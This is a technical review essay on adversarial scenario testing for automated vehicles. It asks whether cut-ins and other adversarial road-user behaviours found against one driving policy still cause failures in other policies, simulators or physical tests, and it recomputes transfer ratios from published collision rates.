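# Whether adversarial traffic behaviour transfers across driving policies, simulators and physical tests

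## What it means for an adversarial behaviour to transfer

In adversarial testing of automated vehicles, a tester chooses the behaviour of another road user, the adversary, to make the software under test fail. This replaces simulating millions of kilometres of ordinary traffic and waiting for a failure. The adversary may be a car that cuts in, a lorry that brakes hard or a pedestrian who steps out late. The software under test is called the driving policy, and the vehicle whose movement it controls is the ego vehicle.

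Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving*, put a simulated car in the lane next to an ego vehicle and trained it to decide when to cut in. At each step the car receives its distance from the ego vehicle along and across the road, the difference in speed, and its own speed and acceleration. It uses these to plan a smooth curve into the ego vehicle's lane. Training rewards the car for raising the risk of a side, corner or frontal collision. Suppose the trained car causes a crash in most runs. The tester would then know something about the ego vehicle's driving policy. The question of transfer is whether the same cut-in would also defeat a different policy, the same policy in another simulator, or a real car on a closed track.

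Yang and colleagues' own formula shows why the answer is not automatic:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta F(\pi_A, \pi_E(\theta), S_c)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the ego vehicle's policy, $\pi_E(\theta)$ is the adversary with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $S_c$ is the set of rules for how the scene changes from one moment to the next, and $F$ measures the harm to the ego vehicle's performance. Only $\theta$ varies, so the result is the best adversary for that particular policy, set of rules and measure of harm. The formula does not cover any other combination.

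### The parts of a test set-up

Even a small change to the driving policy can alter what an adversary learns. In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) tested two copies of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. The copies differed only in their minimum gap, which was 10 metres in one and 20 metres in the other. Against each copy, the researchers trained three lead cars to get as close to the follower as they could without a collision. The lead cars trained against the 10-metre copy always braked less hard than those trained against the 20-metre copy.

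Tests also differ in the input they give the policy. Many supply the exact position and speed of every road user, known as the ground truth, and leave out sensors. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) instead edited recorded LiDAR data (laser range scans) so that each displaced car appeared in its new place and hid the area behind it from the sensor. They then ran complete driving systems on the edited data. For one of the four systems, the average precision of object detection fell from 81.7% to 72.7% in the adversarial scenes. Part of the harm may therefore have come through perception, which a test on ground truth would have missed. A policy can also hit a vehicle it has detected. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionDrive, a planner that works from camera images, had detected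 the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions on a photorealistic benchmark.

The simulator keeps track of the scene, moves the rest of the traffic and produces the policy's observations. It usually includes a vehicle dynamics model, the equations that turn steering, throttle and brake into motion. A common choice is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and computes the path from speed and steering angle. Some simulations omit even this. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes one that places the ego vehicle every half second exactly where its plan had put it, so a plan that real brakes could not carry out would presumably still work there.

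The last part is the failure criterion, and the result can depend on it. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) tested two lane-changing policies against learned adversaries. The learned policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs in ordinary traffic but crashed in 90.6% of runs with adversaries. The policy with hand-written rules got stuck in most runs with adversaries. A tester who counts only collisions would find a serious problem in just the learned policy, while one who counts unfinished lane changes would find a serious problem in both.

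The tester finds an adversary in one set-up, the source, then changes one part of that set-up and runs the adversary in the new one, the target, without searching or training again. If the adversary still causes failures, it transfers. Wang and colleagues use "source" and "target" for the narrower case in which only the driving policy changes. The tester changes one part at a time because, if a cut-in is run with a new policy and a new simulator together and the crash disappears, either change could be responsible.

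Driving policies also crash without an adversary, so the count of failures needs a baseline. In *AdvDiffuser*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) replayed recorded traffic around a rule-based planner and got collisions in 8.45% of scenes, partly because recorded cars never yield. That is the planner's baseline collision rate. Only collisions above the target policy's baseline are attributed to the adversary, and the transfer ratio compares this excess with the excess from an adversary made for the target.

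### What the tester carries over

The simplest thing to transfer is a fixed scenario, a recording of the adversary's motion that plays back unchanged whatever the ego vehicle does. Testers usually find one by search. In *AdvSim*, Wang and colleagues picked a car near the ego vehicle, altered its acceleration and the curvature of its path at successive moments, ran the driving system on the altered scene and scored the resulting plan. An optimiser then used the scores so far to choose the next alteration. Their preferred method, Bayesian optimisation, used 75 trials and found more collisions than a genetic algorithm that used 1,600.

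When a test is defined by a set of scenario parameters, the target set-up generates the motion afresh from them instead of replaying a recording. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reduces a class of junction tests to four numbers: the ego vehicle's starting speed, and the starting distances of the ego vehicle, an arriving vehicle and a vehicle ahead from the point where their paths conflict. Other parameter sets add a start delay or tie the adversary's speed to the ego vehicle's. *OSC2Runner* (2026) scripts a heavy lorry's cut-in in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The lorry is set to go about 20 km/h faster than the ego vehicle's nominal 35 km/h while it overtakes, and 10 km/h slower than that when it brakes. Scenario parameters can also be searched, and there are far fewer numbers to search than in a recording.

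Yang and colleagues' cut-in car is a third kind of adversary, the reactive adversary. It is a program that chooses its next move from what the ego vehicle is doing, trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The program itself is transferred to the target, so the path it drives there can be new. The role of adversary can also pass from one car to another. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rescores the surrounding vehicles at every step and, if another vehicle becomes the greater threat, switches the attack to it, which happened in 12–16% of runs. Reactive behaviour can also come from a procedure that chooses among manoeuvres during the run. In *DynNPC* (2024), a vehicle with no manoeuvre under way picks its next one based on the ego vehicle's current behaviour.

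The tactic an adversary learns depends partly on chance. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) reports that lead cars from separate training runs learned markedly different tactics. One repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the car behind was close and accelerating hard, then braked as hard as it could. A single trained adversary is therefore only one sample of a policy's weaknesses, and its failure to transfer may reflect that particular adversary as much as the target.

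Both search and reinforcement learning need many runs, which can take too much computation with the real policy in the loop. Testers then use a surrogate, which stands in for the policy or simulator they will finally test. Seyam and colleagues copied the planning part of a camera-based planner and put a small network in front of it that accepts ground-truth positions instead of images. Finding 50 scenes this way took about 30 GPU-hours; they estimate that a search rendering video for every candidate would take 4,300. With a surrogate, however, the attack must already transfer once, from the surrogate to the planner it imitates. Xie and colleagues saw the strongest attacks where the attacker's model was structurally similar to the planner under attack. They took this as support for the intuition that a vehicle is easier to hit when the attacker can predict it better.

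### Open loop, closed loop and the problem of pace

In an open-loop test, the tester scores the policy's plan but nothing the policy does changes what follows, whereas in a closed-loop test every action changes the next situation. *When the Score Becomes the Target* uses both tests over the same four seconds. The open-loop test scores one four-second plan against recorded traffic. In the closed-loop test, the policy produces a new plan every half second, eight in all, each starting from where the last one left the car. A policy that overlooks a cut-in at first can therefore recover in the closed-loop test but not in the open-loop one.

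Wang and colleagues' results are open-loop. Each planner receives one second of LiDAR data and produces a single five-second plan, which counts as a collision if it runs into any other road user, whether or not the researchers altered that road user's path. When such a scenario "transfers", two planners have produced similarly bad plans from the same opening second of data. That is informative, but it does not show that both would crash. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scores cannot measure errors that build up, interaction between road users, or recovery.

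How much open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree depends on the score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The overall scores rank the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though some methods rank differently on the two benchmarks. For NAVSIM's collision score alone, the correlation is only 0.45, and this figure is the relevant one here because adversarial testing is about collisions. However, eight methods is a small sample, and the benchmarks differ in more than the loop. NAVSIM uses real recordings, while Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists controller details and simulator dynamics among the reasons for such disagreements.

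*DriveE2E* (2025) uses a mixed arrangement, in which the ego vehicle drives in closed loop while all the other vehicles replay recorded paths. Any fixed scenario in a closed-loop simulator works this way, so whether an adversarial behaviour appears to transfer can depend on the target policy's speed. Suppose the source policy drives at 15 m/s and reaches a point 45 metres ahead after three seconds, just as the recorded adversary swerves across it. A target policy that prefers 12 m/s is still nine metres, or 0.75 seconds, short of that point. It may well avoid a collision, and the tester may mistake a slow policy for a robust one. Replay can also produce false failures, because a recorded car can run into a slow ego vehicle from behind even though no driver in the original scene made that mistake.

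*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit rules for the timing of hazards that emerge from behind other vehicles. Hazards that start from a standstill wait until the ego vehicle reaches a set position and speed, while moving hazards follow a fixed timetable. If the ego vehicle is more than 0.2 seconds behind the reference vehicle when a timetabled hazard comes into view, the run cannot count as a safe response, even without a collision. This limit matters because a shift in timing can change which of two policies looks safer. In matched encounters with cyclists, more time between first sight and contact cut the collision rate of one planner, PDM-Closed, from 59.1% to 5.5%, but the rate tended to rise for LatentDriver, a learned planner.

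An adversarial manoeuvre that starts on a trigger can handle many of the differences in pace between source and target, and an adversary that reacts throughout can handle more. But the more flexible the adversary is, the harder it is to be sure that the same event happened in both. If a reactive car forces a crash in the target in a way it never did in the source, its ability to cause crashes has transferred, but the original failure may not have.

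### Four readings of a failure

The first possible explanation for a repeated crash is that many policies share a weakness, which is what testers hope to find. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports a result roughly like this. On 82 altered scenes with a braking lead vehicle, the learned planner Flow Planner failed in 57%, up from 14% on the same scenes before alteration. Diffusion Planner, another learned planner, failed in 28%, up from 9%. Both failed several times as often after the alteration, but the increase was much larger for Flow Planner.

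The failure may also be specific to one policy. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent* showed adversaries adapting to a single parameter, and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports that an adversary fine-tuned against one policy learns to exploit that policy's weaknesses. When *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) applied one attack method to three policies, the Intelligent Driver Model's failures were spread evenly across front, side and rear impacts, while a partly learned policy performed adequately at low speed but failed at high speed.

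A third possibility is an encounter in which no driver could have avoided a crash. Xiao and colleagues judge each crash against reference drivers because a collision count alone cannot distinguish these encounters from real failures of the policy. Seyam and colleagues discarded 15% of their attacks because, after a one-second reaction delay, no escape path stayed at least four metres from the attacker. In some of Ma and colleagues' encounters, only a driver who could have seen the hazard sooner would have had a safe way out.

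Finally, the crash may come from an error in one simulator. Zhu and colleagues limit the ego vehicle's braking to 6 m/s², but a good car on dry asphalt can brake harder. A cut-in that requires braking at 7 m/s² would cause a crash in their simulation under any driving policy, even though such a car could avoid it on the road.

The four readings predict different patterns when the tester changes one part at a time:

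| Reading | Other policies, same simulator | Same policy, another simulator or a track | A careful reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Many crash | Still crashes | Avoids the crash |
| Fault of one policy | Most cope | Still crashes | Avoids the crash |
| Unsurvivable encounter | All crash | Still crashes | Crashes too |
| Simulator error | Many may crash | Copes | May crash if it runs in the same faulty simulator |

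Swapping policies inside one simulator can distinguish only the second row from the others. The other three can all produce a high transfer rate, so that rate alone is weak evidence of a general weakness. The table also assumes that the adversary and the target meet. An ego vehicle that arrives a second late and misses the adversary will appear to cope under any of the four readings.

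## Replaying adversarial scenarios against other driving policies

To test whether fixed scenarios transfer between driving policies, a tester saves the scenarios found against one policy and runs other policies on them. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) predicted that if a surrounding vehicle has learned to hit one automated vehicle and the tester swaps in another, the new one will most likely be in no danger. Published collision rates suggest that some of the danger carries over, but the amount depends heavily on the baseline.

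### The transfer matrix and the transfer ratio

With four policies, a tester can build a set of scenarios against each one and run every policy on every set. The sixteen collision rates form a transfer matrix, with a row for each source policy and a column for each target policy. Let $c(s,t)$ be the collision rate of target $t$ on the scenarios built against source $s$, and let $c_0(t)$ be the target's baseline collision rate on the same scenes, unaltered. The diagonal entries, $c(t,t)$, are the policies' collision rates on scenarios built against them.

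A raw rate of 25% means little by itself. It is a rise of five points for a policy that already crashes in 20% of the unaltered scenes, and a rise of twenty for one that crashes in 5%. Policies also differ in how much harm any attack can do them, so a ten-point rise may be close to the maximum for one policy and a modest result for another. The transfer ratio adjusts for both:

$$R(s,t) = \frac{c(s,t) - c_0(t)}{c(t,t) - c_0(t)}$$

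At a ratio of 1, the borrowed scenarios cause as many extra collisions as scenarios made for the target. At 0 they cause no extra collisions, and below 0 the target collides less often than in the unaltered scenes. Values above 1 are possible because a search against the target may miss its worst scenarios. The studies below do not report this ratio, so the values here are calculated from their published collision rates.

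The ratio compares totals, so it can hide changes in individual scenes. If an alteration prevents ten of the target's old crashes and causes ten new ones, the ratio is 0 even though the adversary caused ten failures. The ratio also becomes unstable when scenarios made for the target add few collisions, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### AdvSim's matrix

*AdvSim* (Wang et al., 2021) includes a complete four-by-four matrix. The driving systems are now old, but the matrix is still useful because it has baselines.

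The researchers started from 5,000 recorded drives of 25 seconds each in North American cities. For each drive, they sampled 100 paths for every manoeuvre the ego vehicle might make, calculated what share hit another road user, and kept the six seconds where that share was highest. This left 3,953 scenes for training and 409 for validation. The scenes were therefore risky before any alteration, which probably explains part of the high baselines.

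In the scenes for the matrix, the search changed one vehicle's acceleration and the curve of its path, and could also shift its starting position, heading and speed within limits. A bicycle model turned these values into a drivable path. Wang and colleagues ruled out any path that hit another road user, or that would hit the ego vehicle if it followed its recorded human-driven route, so the ego vehicle always had at least one safe response. Bayesian optimisation then looked for paths that scored highly on collisions and on the distance between the system's plan and the human driver's route.

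All four systems plan from LiDAR and a map:

- IL, for imitation learning, is a network that predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly.
- NMP, the Neural Motion Planner, predicts a cost for each location and chooses its path accordingly.
- PLT detects other road users, predicts their motion, and then picks a path using a set of interpretable safety costs whose weights it has learned.
- P3 predicts which areas other road users will occupy and plans around them.

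The matrix gives the percentage of scenes in which each system's five-second plan led to a collision.

| Scenarios found against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered scenes) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

PLT crashed in 22.2% of the scenarios found against P3, compared with 12.1% of the unaltered scenes and 31.6% of the scenarios made for PLT. The transfer ratio is (22.2 − 12.1)/(31.6 − 12.1), or about 0.52, so the scenarios found against P3 caused roughly half as many extra collisions as those made for PLT. For scenarios found against NMP and replayed against P3, the same calculation gives (14.0 − 8.5)/(32.0 − 8.5), or about 0.23. For those found against IL and replayed against P3, it gives (6.8 − 8.5)/(32.0 − 8.5), or about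 −0.07, which is negative because P3 crashed less often in them than in the unaltered scenes.

| Transfer ratio, by source | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 1 | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| NMP | 0.94 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| PLT | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| P3 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1 |

The ratios in the first column should be read with caution because even the scenarios made for IL raised its collision rate by only 4.8 points, or about 20 scenes if the results come from the 409 validation scenes. Ten fewer added collisions on those scenarios would roughly double every other ratio in the column. Raw collision rates are also most misleading for IL. Its 26.4% on P3's scenarios is the highest off-diagonal rate in the matrix, but IL already crashed in 20.4% of the unaltered scenes, so the rise is 6 points. PLT's lower rate of 22.2% on the same scenarios is a rise of 10 points.

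Excluding IL as a target leaves nine ratios, with a median of 0.20 and only one above 0.5. For these systems, a replayed scenario typically kept about a fifth of its effect when the driving policy changed.

P3's drop of 1.7 points is about seven of the 409 scenes, which chance could easily produce, so the negative ratios probably do not mean that IL's scenarios make roads safer for P3. The search could also cause a small drop, because it alters a vehicle that was already close to the ego vehicle. If P3 hit that vehicle in the unaltered scene, moving it to cause trouble for IL may take it out of P3's way. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and the safe conclusion is only that IL's scenarios did not transfer to PLT or P3.

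Open-loop scoring limits the matrix more than sample size does. On the scenarios made for it, P3 had collided in 3.9% of scenes after three seconds and in 32.0% after five, so nearly nine-tenths of its collisions fell in the last two seconds of a plan it could not revise. In closed loop, some of the shared failures might disappear, and each policy's reactions might change the scene in ways that cause new ones.

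### Do more robust sources give better scenarios?

Wang and colleagues say that scenarios found against P3 transfer better because P3 is the more robust system, as measured by its collision rate on the unaltered scenes. This is reasonable, because a policy that rarely crashes should crash only in hard scenarios, which should also be hard for other policies. A weak policy may crash in scenarios that other policies handle easily.

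On that measure the order, from most to least robust, is P3, PLT, NMP, IL. Any two sources have two targets in common, which makes twelve comparisons. The more robust source caused more collisions in ten of them. Both exceptions compare PLT with NMP. NMP was less robust than PLT, but its scenarios caused more collisions for IL (24.9% against 21.2%) and slightly more for P3 (14.0% against 13.1%). The other ten comparisons all include P3 or IL as a source. The matrix therefore supports the narrower claims that P3 was a good source and IL a poor one, but it does not establish a trend across all four.

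There are other explanations for both. IL's scenarios barely harmed IL itself, so they may have had little effect to transfer. This doesn't explain why P3 was a better source than NMP, since the search raised NMP's own collision rate by 27.7 points and P3's by only 23.5. P3's scenarios may have transferred well to PLT because the two systems share a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the input. But PLT's scenarios transferred weakly to P3, with a ratio of 0.20, slightly below that of scenarios from NMP, which has a different design. Xie and colleagues, who later retested AdvSim alongside learned attackers, also emphasised similarity between attacker and target.

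The claim also depends on what "robust" means. When each of the four systems was tested on scenarios made for it, IL had the lowest collision rate, at 25.2%. By that measure it was the most robust, yet it was the worst source of transferable scenarios. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) also found a difference between ordinary and adversarial performance in closed loop. It tested two planners on 25 scenes in which another car cut in and then braked, and the planner that was better under normal conditions deteriorated more. A tester who picks the planner with the best benchmark score as the source may therefore not get the most transferable scenarios. It is safer to search against several planners and record which one each scenario came from.

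### Challenger: filtering scenes instead of searching against a policy

AdvSim tested systems that used LiDAR. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four planners that work from camera images: UniAD (2023), VAD (2023), SparseDrive (2024) and DiffusionDrive (2024). This required generating video of adversarial traffic.

The researchers began with scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second drives, and picked a background vehicle at random as the adversary. A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving generated a batch of paths, and a simulated controller and bicycle model made them physically feasible. A scoring function gave higher scores to paths that stayed on the road and passed close to the ego vehicle without touching anything. The researchers added noise to the best paths and refined them over further rounds, then used a video generator to render the scene from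 six cameras. They discarded any scene in which the ego vehicle could not safely follow its recorded route.

None of these steps uses a driving policy. The adversary targets the ego vehicle's recorded path, and a planner is given the scene only after it is complete. This matters for the study's transfer claim because there is no source planner of the kind AdvSim had.

The resulting dataset has 156 scenes and 6,115 samples, each a moment when a planner produces a three-second plan. All four planners did much worse on it. The table gives the average percentage of samples with a collision. The middle column is the better baseline because its ordinary scenes went through the same video generator and so have the same visual flaws.

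| Planner | Original video | Re-rendered ordinary scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 |
| SparseDrive | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.67 |

To measure transfer, the researchers took a pool of adversarial scenes and used one planner as a filter. They kept the scenes in which that planner collided in at least one sample, ran the other three on them, and counted a scene as a failure if a planner collided at least once. They repeated this with each planner as the filter. Xu and colleagues printed the percentages in the 2026 conference version:

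| Filter planner | UniAD fails | VAD fails | SparseDrive fails | DiffusionDrive fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 81.5 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| VAD | 68.8 | – | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| SparseDrive | 44.7 | 59.6 | – | 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 | – |
| No filter (estimate) | 52 | 62 | 60 | 64 |

These rates look high, and the researchers take them as a sign that current planners may share vulnerabilities. But if most scenes in the pool are hard for every planner, the rates would be high without any filter. Checking this requires the failure rate on the whole pool, which the study does not give.

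The last row estimates the unfiltered failure rates. Each percentage in the rows above is the number of scenes in which both planners failed, divided by the number in which the filter planner failed. The number of scenes in which UniAD and VAD both failed is the same whichever is the filter, and 66 fits both percentages, since 66 of 81 is 81.5% and 66 of 96 is 68.8%. All twelve percentages fit a single pool of scenes in which UniAD failed in 81, VAD in 96, SparseDrive in 94 and DiffusionDrive in 100. If that pool was the 156-scene dataset, the unfiltered failure rates were about 52%, 62%, 60% and 64%.

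On this estimate, filtering raised the failure rate only within two pairs of policies. UniAD and VAD were each 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to fail in scenes where the other failed than in the unfiltered set. For SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, the increase was 20 to 21 points. The other eight rates were slightly below the unfiltered ones, so a SparseDrive failure, for example, gave no reason to expect UniAD to fail in the same scene.

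The pool size is an assumption. In a larger pool, the unfiltered rates would be lower and filtering would look more useful in every case. The gap between the rates within pairs (69% to 85%) and across pairs (45% to 63%) would remain, because it doesn't depend on pool size. Planners from the same period seem to share some weaknesses that the other pair lacks. The pattern is similar but starker for attacks on camera images. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that image noise transferred partially within a planner family and almost not at all between families.

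The failure criterion also inflates the rates, because a scene has about 39 samples and counts as a failure if any one of them contains a collision. On the re-rendered ordinary scenes, UniAD's three-second plans collided in 0.64% of samples, or about 39 colliding samples across 150 scenes. If each of those fell in a different scene, UniAD would have failed in about a quarter of scenes with no adversary at all. The true figure is probably lower, since collisions tend to cluster, but the study has no per-scene baseline to confirm this. It is also impossible to compute a transfer ratio in AdvSim's sense, because the filter planner fails by construction in 100% of the scenes it selects, which makes the diagonal of the matrix uninformative.

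### How SafeBench selected its scenarios

A different group, Xu, Ding and colleagues, had already used planners in closed loop as filters to build a benchmark, *SafeBench* (2022). They placed each of eight common types of pre-crash situation, such as a vehicle running a red light, on ten routes in the CARLA simulator. They produced the scenarios with four scenario generators: AdvSim, two other methods that search for harmful starting positions or trajectories, and a rule-based generator from CARLA that tries combinations of scenario parameters on a grid.

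Some generators need a policy to attack, so the researchers trained a surrogate on ordinary traffic with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The generators produced 3,140 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario against four driving policies, trained with the algorithms DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO, and kept the 2,352 (75%) in which at least two policies crashed.

| Generator | Surrogate's collision rate before selection (%) | After selection (%) | Scenarios kept (%) |
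|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 48.9 | 78.9 | 60.1 |
| AdvSim | 62.0 | 78.7 | 73.1 |
| CARLA's rule-based generator | 67.0 | 77.3 | 85.5 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4 | 81.1 | 82.1 |

The paper treats the last column as a measure of transfer. By that measure, the rule-based generator kept the most scenarios, although it was not the most effective against the surrogate. Scenarios tuned less closely to one policy may work against more policies.

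However, the selection rule itself raises collision rates, even when the policies have nothing in common. Suppose four policies each crash in half of all scenarios, independently of one another. Of the sixteen equally likely combinations of crash and no crash, eleven include at least two crashes. Those eleven contain 28 crashes in 44 runs, so discarding the scenarios with fewer than two crashes raises the average collision rate from 50% to 64%. A fifth independent policy with the same crash rate would still crash in 50% of the selected scenarios.

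*SafeBench* then scored what appear to be the same four policies on the selected scenarios. Their collision rates were 78.0% for DDPG, 82.9% for SAC, 78.3% for TD3 and 60.3% for PPO, an average of 75%. Under the selection rule, the average could not have been below 50%. The figures are still useful for comparing the four policies, but not for estimating how often a new policy would crash. To estimate that, Xu and colleagues would have needed to test at least one policy that wasn't used to select the scenarios.

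Of the four policies, SAC had the best overall score in ordinary traffic (0.833) and the worst on the selected scenarios (0.497). The researchers see a trade-off between ordinary and safety-critical performance. But at least one of the generators searched against a SAC surrogate, so SAC may have done badly because some scenarios were in effect tailored to it.

During selection, the four policies also received only the same four values: the distance to the next waypoint, forward speed, turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle ahead. None of these describes a car approaching from the side. If all four policies hit such a car, the shared input is the likely cause, and a policy with a wider view might avoid it.

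Lane changes are another doubtful case. With the rule-based generator, the surrogate crashed in 32% of lane-change scenarios, yet every lane-change scenario passed selection, so at least two of the four policies crashed in each one. Perhaps the adversary was very effective against those policies, or perhaps they could not change lanes reliably in any traffic. Running the same routes without the adversary would distinguish these explanations, but the selection procedure lacks this baseline, $c_0(t)$.

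Such a rule removes failures specific to one policy, which is sensible for a compact benchmark meant to challenge many systems. It keeps failures that reveal general weaknesses, but also crashes that no driver could have avoided and crashes caused by errors in CARLA. A developer working on a single policy may find the discarded quarter of scenarios more useful, since some of them expose faults that only that policy has.

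### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

Recent closed-loop studies have better planners and more realistic interaction than AdvSim did, but they tend to fill in only part of a transfer matrix, often the diagonal. *Evaluation as Evolution*, for instance, reports failure rates of 51.4% for a rule-based policy, 51.4% for the Intelligent Driver Model and 25.7% for a partly learned policy. The adversary adapted to each policy in turn, so these are values of $c(t,t)$. The partly learned policy was harder to defeat, but the study did not test it on the scenarios that defeated the other two.

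*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) adds an ordinary-traffic baseline. In its closed-loop tests, UniAD and VAD both had overall scores and completion rates above 0.8 in ordinary traffic, and both planners' results dropped markedly when adversarial vehicles joined. *Challenger* tested the same two planners only in open loop, and their weakness under adversarial traffic evidently persists in closed loop. The comparison does not show whether they fail in the same scenes.

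*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports both a baseline and a diagonal. Its method feeds each planner's intended path into the scenario generator, so every scenario is made for the planner it tests. For a planner that keeps a constant velocity, at-fault collisions rose from 8.0% to 17.3% of scenes, while other collisions fell from 10.4% to 6.3%. The increase is 9.3 percentage points if one counts only at-fault collisions and 5.2 points if one counts all of them. This choice could change a transfer ratio just as much, so a tester should decide which collisions to count before looking at the results.

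Adversarial scenarios can also be generated without a source policy. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* computes the attacker's path against an ego vehicle that keeps to its original motion, then computes a safe response. Learned planners failed more often on the resulting scenarios than on the unaltered scenes, even though the attacker was not adapted to any planner's reactions. Such scenarios would make a good control for transfer experiments. If scenarios made for one planner cause no more failures in a second planner than these do, the search against the first planner added nothing that transfers.

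For learned adversaries, Xiao and colleagues fill in one row, by keeping the adversary fixed while they replace the planner.

Seyam and colleagues exchanged scenarios between two planners, but they measured how much the scenarios helped in training, not how often they made the other planner collide. They generated 50 scenes against SparseDrive and 50 against DiffusionDrive, fine-tuned the planners on them, and tested the planners in closed loop on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark of photorealistic collision scenarios. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points, from 37.5% to 19.2%, when it was trained on the scenes generated against it, and by 6.7 points when it was trained on SparseDrive's. SparseDrive also improved most with its own scenes, from 28.0% to 12.2%, but the choice of scenes made less difference to it.

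This result may not conflict with *Challenger*, where SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive failed together more often than any other pair, because the two studies built their scenes differently. *Challenger*'s adversaries targeted a recorded path, so neither planner influenced the scenes. Seyam and colleagues followed the gradients of each planner's own planning head, which steers the search towards that planner's particular faults. Two planners can share many failures on neutral scenes and still have different faults that a targeted search would find. Two planners that crash in the same scene may also need to learn different corrections. Seyam and colleagues' results do not separate these explanations. Testing each original planner in closed loop on the other's 50 scenes, before any fine-tuning, would help to separate them.

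## Learned adversaries facing a policy they were not trained on

Unlike a fixed scenario, a reactive adversary can adjust its timing when a new ego vehicle arrives late. But it learned how ego vehicles behave from a single policy, and the new one may behave differently.

### How training ties an adversary to one policy

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reactive adversary in Highway-Env, a simple simulator of multi-lane roads. They worked in three steps:

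1. They put an ego vehicle among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and trained its policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. They kept that policy unchanged and trained an adversary against it with another algorithm, TD3.
3. They trained a new ego policy in traffic that contained the trained adversaries.

The adversary receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, its choices are close to random. When a choice leads to a crash by the ego vehicle, the algorithm raises its estimate of that choice's value in that situation, so the adversary makes it more often.

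The original ego policy earned less reward among the trained adversaries, and the new ego policy did better among them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the adversaries on a policy outside this training sequence, so the experiment explains the training but does not measure transfer.

The dependence on one policy comes from those estimates. From the adversary's side, the ego vehicle is part of the environment. If the adversary takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the probability that situation $s'$ comes next is

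$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_A(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $b$ is the ego vehicle's action, $\pi_A$ is its policy and $T$ stands for the rules of the simulator. A new target policy replaces $\pi_A$. This changes $P$ even if the simulator stays the same, but the adversary's estimates still reflect the old reactions. They are least reliable in situations that the source policy never got into, because the adversary has no experience of them.

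Such a dependence could arise from the rewards in this experiment. The ego vehicle earned 0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed and 0.3 for staying in the right-hand lane. These rewards encourage a policy to drive fast in that lane, so an adversary could do well by learning to brake or cut in there. The same tactic would be much less effective against a slower target that tends to drive in the middle of the road.

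### Habits of one policy and limits of all of them

A simple calculation distinguishes adversaries that exploit behaviour specific to the source policy, such as late braking, from those that exploit a limit every policy shares, such as the distance a car needs to slow down.

Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when another car, at a steady 10 m/s, cuts in ahead. The ego vehicle stays in its lane and can brake at 6 m/s². If it starts braking after $t$ seconds, the gap it needs, in metres, is

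$$10t + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 10t + 8.3$$

A source policy that takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs 23.3 metres to stop, while a target policy that takes 0.5 seconds needs 13.3 metres. An adversary that cuts in 18 metres ahead makes the source crash but not the target, because the attack relies on the source's late braking. If the adversary cuts in 8 metres ahead, both policies crash, and so would one that braked instantly.

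Both cut-ins make the source policy crash and earn the adversary the same reward, so a tester can't tell from a high collision rate in training which one the adversary has learned. The 8-metre cut-in would transfer perfectly, but the tester would learn nothing from it about how well either policy reacts. The useful adversaries defeat many policies but leave enough room for a careful driver to avoid a crash.

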